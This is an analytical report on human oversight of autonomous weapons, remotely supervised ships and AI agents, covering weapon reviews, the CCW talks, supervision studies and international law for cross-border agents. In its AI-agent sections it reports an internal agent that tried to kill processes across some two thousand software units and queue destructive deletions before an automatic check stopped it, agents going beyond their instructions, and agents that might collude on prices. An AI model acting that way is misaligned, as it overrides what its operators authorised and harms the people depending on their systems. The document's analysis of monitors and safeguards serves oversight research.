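### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, without international oversight, and need not publish the result. The United States, though not a party to the Protocol, has carried out such reviews as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

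Reviews suit weapons such as rifles, which keep behaving as they did in testing, but a software update can change which objects a system classes as targets. Governments have been discussing this in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, says that states should repeat the review when a modification significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets.

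The draft asked states to conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wanted those words deleted because the review is already a legal obligation for parties to the Protocol. Türkiye, by contrast, insisted that each state review weapons only according to its own obligations.

The range of things a state has to review may also be growing. The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes an autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. That wording would have excluded a military weather station that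 sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might cover sensors and analytical software merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. If so, states might have to review things that nobody would call a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended this.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, clarified another part of the definition on the last day, according to the United Nations transcript. A particular formation that military staff pick out themselves is a specific group of targets. If they set only a category and the system decides which objects within it to engage, the system still falls within the definition. This distinction is useful for AI agents generally because it separates choosing the object of an action from only describing the kind of object.

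### Two formulas for human control

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the experts that it and Stop Killer Robots have consistently called for such control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has done the same. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to secure it.

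The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in a 2012 Defense Department directive that it reissued in 2023. The United Kingdom has used "context-appropriate human involvement". The experts' December 2025 draft combined elements of these positions in "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The two formulas differ mainly over whether there is a minimum. "Meaningful" implies a level of control that every weapon must meet, while "context-appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and its surroundings. Under the second, a government could conclude that almost no control is appropriate in an empty stretch of ocean. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, so the measures attached to it matter more than the wording.

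In the December draft, these measures included a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system was not to change its mission significantly, including by learning, without human intervention. Someone had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon had to be able to neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", the draft allowed a self-neutralising weapon that its operators could not influence after launch, so long as they had confined it tightly enough beforehand.

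Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, supported a similar list of measures and urged states to adopt the draft or something stronger. It also asked them to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". They seem not to have done so. Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch used the same order when he presented the adopted report a week later. In that order, "human" clearly describes the judgement, but the control could in principle belong to a machine. The new order would suit a government that wanted software to supervise software.

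Türkiye also put on record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point fits the draft's own measures. The first is more damaging, because it would leave the phrase with no independent effect. Russia went further the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of the preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate called human control an important element of compliance but left its forms and methods to each state. No state could be shown to have fallen short of such a standard. Austria, by contrast, said that humans must always remain in control and warned against many differing national interpretations.

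Many governments accepted less than they wanted. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, Switzerland called the chair's revised text a minimum, and Canada, France and South Korea were willing to accept it as it stood. The chair, In den Bosch, had by then removed a paragraph dealing with manufacture, among other things. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

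The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two additions that do not depend on either formula: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time and then give back. A system that still lists the bus as a target will destroy a civilian vehicle, whereas a tank does not become a civilian object between the decision and the strike. Restricting targets is the more practical approach, because an outsider can check compliance with a rule about permitted targets far more easily than the quality of someone's judgement. Earlier drafts had contained the second restriction, but the chair's draft for the final session did not.

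### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW took up the experts' report at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had judged the report weaker than the progress behind it but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had listed 42 states, including 14 NATO members but not the United Kingdom, that considered the draft elements ready for negotiation.

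JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

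The United States wanted voluntary norms. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, also lists Israel among the opponents and gives the number of countries that wanted binding rules as around 100. Supporters of new rules see gaps in accountability because present law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, in den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

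Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts previously had to formulate elements "without prejudging" what kind of instrument might contain them, and they now have to draft the instrument itself. But the governments that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

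### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 severely strained these rules. *Newsweek* reported in November that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause is disputed. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These remain allegations, since the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*. The Next Web reported in June that Maven was said to be running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part,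 if any, Claude had played in this strike.

If Amodei's general description holds for Minab and an officer approved the target, that approval was, on paper, the closest of the four degrees of human involvement. Its value depends on what the officer could see and had time to check. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. If the database entry was out of date, an officer who checked the recommendation only against that database would have found no discrepancy. Verification would have required a source independent of the system, such as a recent image or a call to an analyst who knew the town.

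If the armed forces argue that such checks were not feasible at that pace, a tribunal should be slow to accept the excuse, because commanders choose the pace. Military considerations do count in deciding what is feasible, and speed in the first hours of a war can protect a country's own forces. But the duty to verify falls on those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and a planner who schedules more strikes than the staff can check has caused the shortage of time. The tribunal should be particularly reluctant when the target is a school, which the Protocol names as a building to presume civilian in case of doubt.

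This framing helps the victims in practice. The strike would be attributable to the state in any case, so the dispute would be about whether the state breached its obligations. A claim that the forces failed to take feasible precautions does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school, so it avoids much of the disagreement over honest mistakes. It also would not matter much whether the error began in the software or in an old file. Criminal charges against the officer would be much harder to sustain, since the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent.

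The new instrument might not cover a case like this. If a person approved each strike, Maven supported a human decision, so it fell outside the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon unless it was part of a larger combination that could have acted alone. A force could then avoid rules on human judgement by having someone press a button, even if that person exercised almost no judgement.

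## Whether a person can intervene in time

Rules that rely on an override assume that someone can notice a problem, understand it and act before it does harm. The IMO's MASS Code, for instance, aims to require human oversight and control of autonomous ships. An overseer needs information about what the machine is doing, enough time to respond, and the authority and means to step in. Simulator experiments have tested some of these conditions for aircraft, cars and ships, and a good deal of data now exists on people who supervise AI agents.

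### Information

An operator can have the right information on the screen and still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it on 80 students, who had to watch gauges and respond to certain events in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid that gave them prompts, which were usually but not always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, most students followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

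Both groups could see the gauges, so the aid had made people worse at watching them. A supervisor has little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. If an officer approved the strike on the school in Minab, this bias is one possible explanation for the approval.

People who supervise ships from shore also get poorer information than a crew on the bridge. For Japan's national trials of autonomous ships, *Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026) proposes a list of the skills they would need. They have to picture the view from the bridge from a flat plot, combine readings that arrive with different delays, and notice when a display has frozen. A frozen display is particularly dangerous because it can look like a quiet sea.

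Boredom may matter less than one would expect. *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* describes a simulator experiment with 32 volunteers, a mix of experienced navigators and gamers. Each volunteer faced two critical events. In one, the ship's software detected the problem and handed over control; in the other, the volunteer had to spot the problem and take over. The experiment varied how long volunteers watched beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), how many ships they supervised (one or three), how long they had to act (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had decision-support software.

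The length of the watch affected boredom but had little effect on performance. This is mildly reassuring, though half an hour is much shorter than a normal watch at sea. Volunteers performed worse without the decision-support software. This is consistent with the flight experiment, because an aid can help people act quickly and still make them less likely to notice what it misses.

### Time

The volunteers also did worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites studies that put the time needed for a safe takeover at around 20 seconds or more, but those studies assume the person is already in the control room. A crew member elsewhere on the ship, with no duty to watch the screens, would presumably need longer.

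Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control of an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when the car prompted them in ordinary traffic. Drivers who had been reading a newspaper were slower and less consistent. A rule based on the average driver would give the slowest far too little time. The study measured only when drivers took control, and they may not yet have understood the traffic around them.

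People usually have more time to intervene on ships than in cars. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) describes a Japanese simulator of a remote operations centre in which the software gave up full control if another vessel was due to pass too close within the next 12 minutes. For a vessel ahead, "too close" could mean within 0.7 nautical miles. A ship travelling at ten knots covers two nautical miles in 12 minutes, and an operator who needs a full minute to understand the situation still has most of that time left. The margin is much smaller if the other vessel turns late or the radar is slow to detect it.

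### Several ships for each operator

Remote operation saves little on crew if every ship needs its own team ashore. But in the experiment with 32 volunteers, those who supervised three ships performed worse than those who supervised one.

In the first stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 trials, each centre could support only one ship at a time. One ship made a 790-kilometre round trip with its autonomous system in use for 97.4% of the outward leg and 99.7% of the return, according to The Nippon Foundation (2024), which launched the programme. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that all four ships in the second stage had passed government inspection by late March 2026, and that the project had tested support for several ships at once. The software could do nearly all the navigation in the first-stage trip, but the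 percentages do not measure how well people coped during the rest or how quickly they could have taken over.

In *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, Murai (2026) reports a test in which experienced captains wore eye trackers and heart sensors while watching four ships at once in replays of real voyages. Where they looked depended on how congested the water was, and their mental workload stayed stable across six scenarios. These results are encouraging, but Murai does not state how many captains took part. The captains also could not take control of a ship in a replay, so they may be comfortable watching four ships but still react too slowly when one needs help.

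The project's planners would vary the number of ships one person watches according to the surroundings. Under the scheme in *Assumptions Regarding the Envisioned MASS* (Kondo 2026), an operator could have three or four ships in open sea with almost no traffic nearby, two in somewhat busier water, and only one in the most demanding conditions. Kondo leaves the exact distances blank, so the scheme offers a method for setting limits but does not yet supply them.

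If one ship develops a problem, its operators concentrate on it and immediately pass the other three to colleagues. This is sensible, but the centre then needs qualified people on standby, which reduces the savings. The colleagues may not have been watching those three ships, so they too will need time to understand what they have taken over.

Regulators can at least gradually increase the number of ships each operator supervises. Massterly, a Norwegian company that supervises ships from land, received approval for one ship in July 2025 and for two per operator in October. It began a three-ship trial in February 2026 after internal testing, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

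### Authority and means to act

There is less evidence on authority than on attention. In Kato's simulator, the remote centre could overrule the autonomous system, and people on board could overrule both. Of the two people ashore, one watched the ship, reported danger and steered on instructions, while the other decided when to start an evasive manoeuvre. A clear ranking avoids the kind of conflict that contributed to the Überlingen collision, where a controller and a collision-avoidance device gave one crew opposite instructions. But dividing the work ashore can delay a response, because the person who first notices a danger may have to convince a colleague before the ship turns.

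Sixteen deck officers, most with at least five years at sea, took part in Kato's study. After the exercises, they rated every proposed skill as necessary and stressed experience on board, especially for the person who makes the decisions. These ratings and comments are informed opinion about what operators need, not a measure of how well they intervened. The conditions were also easy, with daylight, light wind, good visibility and a link that the researchers assumed would never drop out for more than two seconds.

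Real control links fail for longer. *The Washington Post* reported in 2014, from US military records, that crews had lost or had trouble with the control link in more than a quarter of the worst crashes of large American military drones since 2001. The figure is old, and because it is a share of crashes rather than flights, it doesn't show how often links fail or how many aircraft then flew home safely by themselves. Still, a link is likely to be worst in some of the situations where the operator most needs it, such as bad weather or an electrical fault.

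Even with a perfect link, a remote operator cannot do physical work on board. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a drill on the MEGURI container ship *Genbu* that tested whether six people, instead of the present eight or nine, could still make the first response to a fire. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, staged on an uncrewed river ferry, in which someone fell overboard, a fire broke out, the passengers had to evacuate, and the ferry lost contact with shore. After contact is lost, only the ferry's own systems, the passengers or the rescuers can do physical tasks on board.

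### How people supervise AI agents

Most of the detailed data on AI agents comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and programmers are not typical users, but the company can observe far more supervision than any ship-simulator study can.

Users start by approving an agent's actions and later move towards monitoring them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

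Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user can easily follow them. The longest turns require sustained attention. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

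Requiring a person's approval has worked less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's commands. They knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

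The testers were not working on their own projects, so a developer who could lose a real database might be more careful. The experiment also had no group that reviewed commands from another source, so it can't distinguish trust in the machine from fatigue with pop-up windows. The cause hardly matters for a rule that requires approval, since the person agrees to something dangerous either way.

In actual use, people approve 97% of these requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts. A plan probably gets more attention because it arrives less often, covers more and is easier to relate to what the user wanted. This supports the MASS Code's approach of having the master approve the voyage plan but not every turn of the rudder.

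Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Users who can turn off these checks will be tempted to do so when the requests become annoying, so an employer or regulator would have to decide which checks users may disable.

### One person and a thousand agents

One researcher was in charge of dozens of agents during the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Attention was a problem for both the researcher and the agents. Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how every theorem depended on others and what still needed proof. Such a record can also help a supervisor check the project's state without reading what each agent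 is doing.

A second run had no such platform and nobody steering it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, starting with some of the results from the first run. A person who stayed awake throughout and divided their attention equally could have given each agent 103 seconds. Smaller teams also work without active human intervention. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions while writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run.

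These projects show that one person can usefully set a goal for a thousand agents. A proof checker verified the agents' work, so the projects are not evidence that one person can supervise that many. The freight company's employee had no comparable tool.

### What carries over from ships to software

People who supervise agents have the same weaknesses as people who supervise ships. They check less when a machine is usually right, and they need time to understand a situation they have not been following. MEGURI's idea of adjusting the number of ships per supervisor to the traffic could also work for agents. An employee might watch twenty agents that sort documents, but only one that moves money.

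It would be harder to decide when an agent is in the equivalent of busy water. A navigator can measure how close another ship will pass and how soon, so designers can set an alarm at 12 minutes. There is no general measure of how close software is to causing harm. An agent can also do more damage with one command than a ship could do within a second of leaving its route. Anthropic reports that an agent working inside the company tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. An automatic check stopped it.

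On the other hand, software is often easier to stop and repair. A ship that stops in a shipping lane can cause a collision, while a coding agent can usually pause without hurting anyone, and its user can restore an earlier version of a file. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Claude classified the actions in the sample without seeing everything that happened afterwards. An agent that deals with outside systems, as the freight agent did, will also take more actions that its user can't undo.

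The people also differ in their qualifications. Kato's participants were qualified officers, and they thought even those qualifications needed to be backed by practical experience. Nobody needs a licence to run an agent, and many users could not judge a dangerous command even if they read it carefully, so more time would not help them much.

### Limits, automatic stops and machine monitors

One response to this evidence is that automated monitoring, within limits people set beforehand, should replace live human attention as the safeguard. The experiment with 1,053 testers strongly supports part of this argument. Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The human testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

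Figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The check does worse when the danger depends on what the user authorised. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be well above or below that. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. If a user asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, it is unclear whether the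 agent may overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not cover some file edits.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the automatic check is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's results. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Where possible, this is the stronger safeguard because it does not depend on a person or a machine recognising a bad action in time.

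The run with 1,000 agents combined both approaches. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no internet access. An automatic check reviewed every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. All outside contact went through a single gateway, so closing it would have cut off every agent at once. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and mathematics suits isolation unusually well, while an agent that books freight has to connect to other companies' computers.

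Limits also protect only against harms that somebody thought of. The freight company's employee had set a spending limit, but the agent caused the outage by sending too many requests, which cost nothing. A cap on requests per minute would have prevented it more reliably than a person watching the log.

An automatic system may still need a person when it meets a case it cannot handle. If its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, Claude Code ends the process instead. This is safe for most coding work, but an agent halfway through a set of linked payments would need a better fallback. A person consulted only twice a month may be more alert than one who clicks "yes" all day, but will also know much less about what the agent has been doing.

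## How much oversight an AI agent acting across borders would need

The agent that shut down the port in state D had a spending limit, a log and an off switch, but nobody was awake to press the switch. Whether international law required more oversight depends mostly on the agent's job, so the five versions below change only the job. In each, the company is based in state A, the agent runs on servers in B, its model comes from a developer in C, and the harm occurs in D.

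### The same agent in five jobs

Suppose A's health ministry runs the agent itself to bring in vaccines. The ministry is an organ of A, so the flood of requests is A's act, however closely officials watched the agent. D must still show that A breached an obligation. The spoiled vaccines help because Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* gives physical harm as an example of how a state could use agents to undermine another's sovereignty. A nine-hour outage alone would be more open to dispute. If the ministry had only hired the company, D would also have to prove that the company acted on A's instructions or under its effective control.

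This gives the ministry a reason to be careful, but perhaps not a strong one. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. The threat of prison or a parliamentary inquiry would not deter an agent that merely does what its user intends. Participants also discussed building agents that refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Such an agent might have stopped before it flooded the port.

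If the agent works for the private freight company, as in the original example, no state is responsible for the flood itself. States A, B and C are responsible at most for their own failure to exercise due diligence. The duty of due diligence binds states in general, but governments dispute whether it covers harm done by software, and it does not specify how much human involvement is needed. At most it requires a state to license and supervise companies.

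Domestic law may require more of the company. Reed and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, users must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, check the input data, keep logs, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. But these duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a booking agent probably isn't one. The EU has also postponed the duties until at least December 2027.

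In the third version, the agent steers a container ship under A's flag, with a remote operations centre in B. The ship hits a quay in D and cuts the power to the refrigerated containers. A is responsible as the flag state, but only for its own supervision. Binding law requires a qualified master in charge and a proper watch, which in practice means somebody monitors the ship and can take over. If A has certified the ship under the voluntary MASS Code, the master must also approve the voyage plan. According to IMO, the centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, so inspectors acting for A would have to survey the centre with B's permission.

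In the fourth case, the agent flies an uncrewed freight aircraft registered in A, and it crashes on the quay. D had to authorise the flight beforehand and could have refused or set conditions. A oversees the operator and the aircraft. ICAO's standards require a remote pilot who monitors the flight and can redirect it, except when the link fails. These standards bind A unless it notifies ICAO that its rules differ. However, the Chicago Convention's duty to control pilotless aircraft protects other civil aircraft, so a crash that endangered none of them might not breach it. D would then have to rely on another failure, such as A issuing a certificate it should have refused.

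The standards are also incomplete. Unmanned Airspace reports that ICAO is still finalising provisions on detecting and avoiding other traffic, on control links, and on intercepting remotely piloted aircraft.

Finally, suppose the agent manages a satellite that A launched and registered. The agent fires the thruster for too long, and a fuel tank falls on the port. A is absolutely liable for the damage, regardless of how much control anyone had. Separately, A had to authorise the company's activity and keep supervising it. If another state procured the launch, D could claim the full amount from that state instead.

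| The agent's job | Which state answers | Human involvement the law requires | Is the rule binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for a ministry | A, for the agent's acts, if they breach an obligation | No set degree; A answers for results even without control | Yes, as customary law |
| Works for a private firm | None for the agent's acts; A, B or C for its own lack of diligence | No set degree; at most, the state authorises and supervises the company | In general yes, but disputed for software |
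| Steers a cargo ship | A, as flag state, for its own lack of diligence | A master monitors and can override; under the MASS Code, the master also approves the voyage plan | Master and watch: yes. MASS Code: no |
| Flies a drone | A, for its oversight of the aircraft and operator; D decides whether to admit the flight | A remote pilot monitors and can override; if nobody can intervene, whatever the authorising states require | Authorisation: yes. ICAO standards: yes, unless a state notifies differences |
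| Manages a satellite | A, for its national activities and as launching state | A authorises and supervises the company; A pays for damage on the ground even without control | Yes |

The strictest responsibility and the most detailed oversight rules cover different agents. State A is most directly responsible for the ministry's agent, but international law has almost no rules on how the ministry must supervise it. The MASS Code has the most detailed oversight rules, but it is voluntary.

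### What the regimes have in common

Five elements recur, though no binding regime has all of them in full.

The first is a responsible person or body that others can identify. A ship has one master at a time, and a remotely piloted aircraft has a remote pilot-in-command. Space law makes a state responsible, though it is not always clear which one, and leaves states to name anyone else in their national licences. The rules on attribution and due diligence do not require a state to name anybody. An employee was in charge of the freight company's agent, but the port's staff had no way of finding out who.

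The regimes also tend to require advance approval with stated limits. Under the MASS Code, approval covers an operational envelope, and a major software update that could affect a system's security or stability requires another survey. Aviation requires a licensed pilot, a certified aircraft, a certified operator and the consent of each state on the route. The Outer Space Treaty requires authorisation but does not list the limits an authorisation should contain. Due diligence has no clear equivalent for software, because the International Law Commission's articles on prior authorisation are not binding and may cover only physical risks. The rules on attribution contain no approval requirement.

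Someone should be able to stop an AI agent or take over from it. The MASS Code gives operators an override, and ICAO's standards are written for aircraft that a pilot can redirect. The space treaties do not mention such a power, though it seems to follow from the duty to supervise, and national laws vary on when officials may use it. Due diligence requires a state to act once it knows of certain harm, so a state with no legal power to suspend a server may be in breach. The rules on attribution do not require that anyone be able to intervene.

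A safe fallback is rarer, and only the MASS Code and ICAO's standards provide for one. The space treaties have no similar rule for a satellite that loses contact with the ground. The rules on attribution and due diligence don't specify what software should do when nobody can reach it.

The regimes differ most in the records they require. The MASS Code calls for logs from which investigators can reconstruct automated decisions. The Chicago Convention requires a journey log book for aircraft on international flights, with details of the aircraft, its crew and each journey, but this would not explain why software changed an aircraft's course. A satellite's entry in the UN register gives its orbit and general function but not what its software did. Due diligence requires monitoring in some cases but does not specify logs, and attribution requires no records.

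Record-keeping probably needs to be compulsory because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a company that monitors closely produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors very little can plausibly plead ignorance. Governments face the same problem, because a state's duty to stop a particular operation begins when it knows, or should know, about it.

None of these regimes requires a person to approve every act. The MASS Code comes closest, since it has the master approve the voyage plan. A remote pilot does not confirm every correction the autopilot makes, and one space licence can cover years of manoeuvres. Even the law on attacks lets planners fix the target, area and duration in advance. Not requiring approval for every act seems sensible, given how often testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands.

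Under a comparable arrangement for the freight agent, an employee would first approve the ports it may contact, the number of requests it may send and the amount it may spend. Someone on duty overnight would be able to stop it. If a port stopped responding, the agent would pause instead of sending more requests. The port would have a phone number to call, and the company would keep the log long enough for investigators in D to ask for it. Nobody would have to approve individual bookings, except perhaps unusually large ones that the company could not cancel.

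### An agent that starts other agents

Suppose the freight agent finds its server too slow, rents capacity in a fifth state, E, and starts forty helpers there. One of them floods the port. The employee launched the first agent but did not know the helpers existed.

If the ministry ran the first agent, A is probably still responsible, because its officials started the chain. A might object that the officials' link to the helper was too remote. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct, from legal causation, which asks whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough. The officials' decision clearly meets the factual test. It should usually meet the legal test too, because agents normally recruit other AI systems, and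 anyone who deploys one should expect that.

If the private company ran it, A has the same duty to regulate the company as before. E now hosts the helper but had no reason to know about it. If A's rules were reasonable and E acted as soon as D contacted it, no state would be responsible for the outage.

The regimes for ships, aircraft and satellites work better because they attach duties to a craft, wherever its software runs. Under the MASS Code, a ship's record lists the remote operations centres approved for it, and any change to the list requires another survey. A navigation agent that moved its work to an unlisted centre in E would therefore take the ship outside its approval. In an emergency handover, an aircraft's new control station must prove that it is authorised. A remains responsible for the satellite even if the helpers that plan the satellite's manoeuvres run in E.

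Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* describes how errors can grow in chains of agents. One agent's mistake becomes a fact for the next, which may take an irreversible step before anyone reviews the whole process. The article proposes asking who delegated authority to the system and limiting that authority beforehand. This works for a chain that one company started, but is less helpful when agents from several organisations cooperate on their own, for instance to fix prices, a possibility that *Law at the Speed of AI* raises. Several people then delegated some authority, but none of them authorised the joint plan, and none of the international regimes has a rule for such cases.

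### An agent that acts faster than anyone can read

An agent can send thousands of requests while a person reads one line of its log. Malik and colleagues warn that a system working at machine speed may cause harm before a commander has any notice. That speed doesn't affect attribution when the ministry runs the agent, but it matters a great deal under due diligence, because B cannot stop an operation that has finished before anyone reports it. D would have to argue that A or B should have required safeguards in advance.

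Under the MASS Code, a flag state should not approve a function that leaves operators without the time or information to take over. Aviation and space practice allow fast automatic action for narrow tasks such as avoiding collisions. Liability for damage a satellite causes on the ground does not depend on how fast the system acted, but after a collision in orbit, fast action would shift the search for fault to decisions made before launch.

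Reed and colleagues expect oversight to move from reviewing records afterwards to monitoring in real time, almost certainly with other AI systems. They cite the Mills Review, conducted for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in 2026, which recommended that the regulator develop AI agents to supervise financial firms. Such a monitor could slow down the freight agent within seconds, but only if someone had set a limit on the number of requests.

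They also warn that agents built on similar models and data may settle on the same strategy without any contact, which would defeat this safeguard. Suppose thirty freight companies use the model from C, and all their agents discover that repeating a request improves the chance of a berth. The port's system could fail even though every agent stayed within a reasonable limit. It would be hard to show that any of the companies, or the states regulating them, had been careless. The developer might see the pattern across its customers, but no treaty requires C to make it look. The port could protect itself by capping the total number of requests it accepts, which is probably more useful to D than any legal claim.

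### A model the developer cannot stop

Now suppose the developer in C published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the freight company downloaded them. C can no longer protect the port by ordering the developer to correct the model or cut off access, because neither step would affect the company's copy.

This makes only a limited difference as long as somebody knows where the copy is running. A can still give orders to the company, and B can still have the server suspended. The rules for ships and aircraft rely on an override that belongs to the operator, not the developer. If the agent manages a satellite, A remains responsible for it. Supervision may even become easier, because a downloaded model stays the same until its operator changes it, so an inspector can test one version knowing that the developer will not replace it.

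C's obligations are difficult to determine. If due diligence applies, C has to meet it mainly before the model's weights are published, by requiring tests and a risk assessment, because it will have few options afterwards. No treaty specifies what those tests should cover. The developer can at least publish information along with the weights. Reed and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing and to inform companies that adapt the models. But this information is generic, because the developer cannot predict how a bank in Frankfurt or a freight company in A will use the model.

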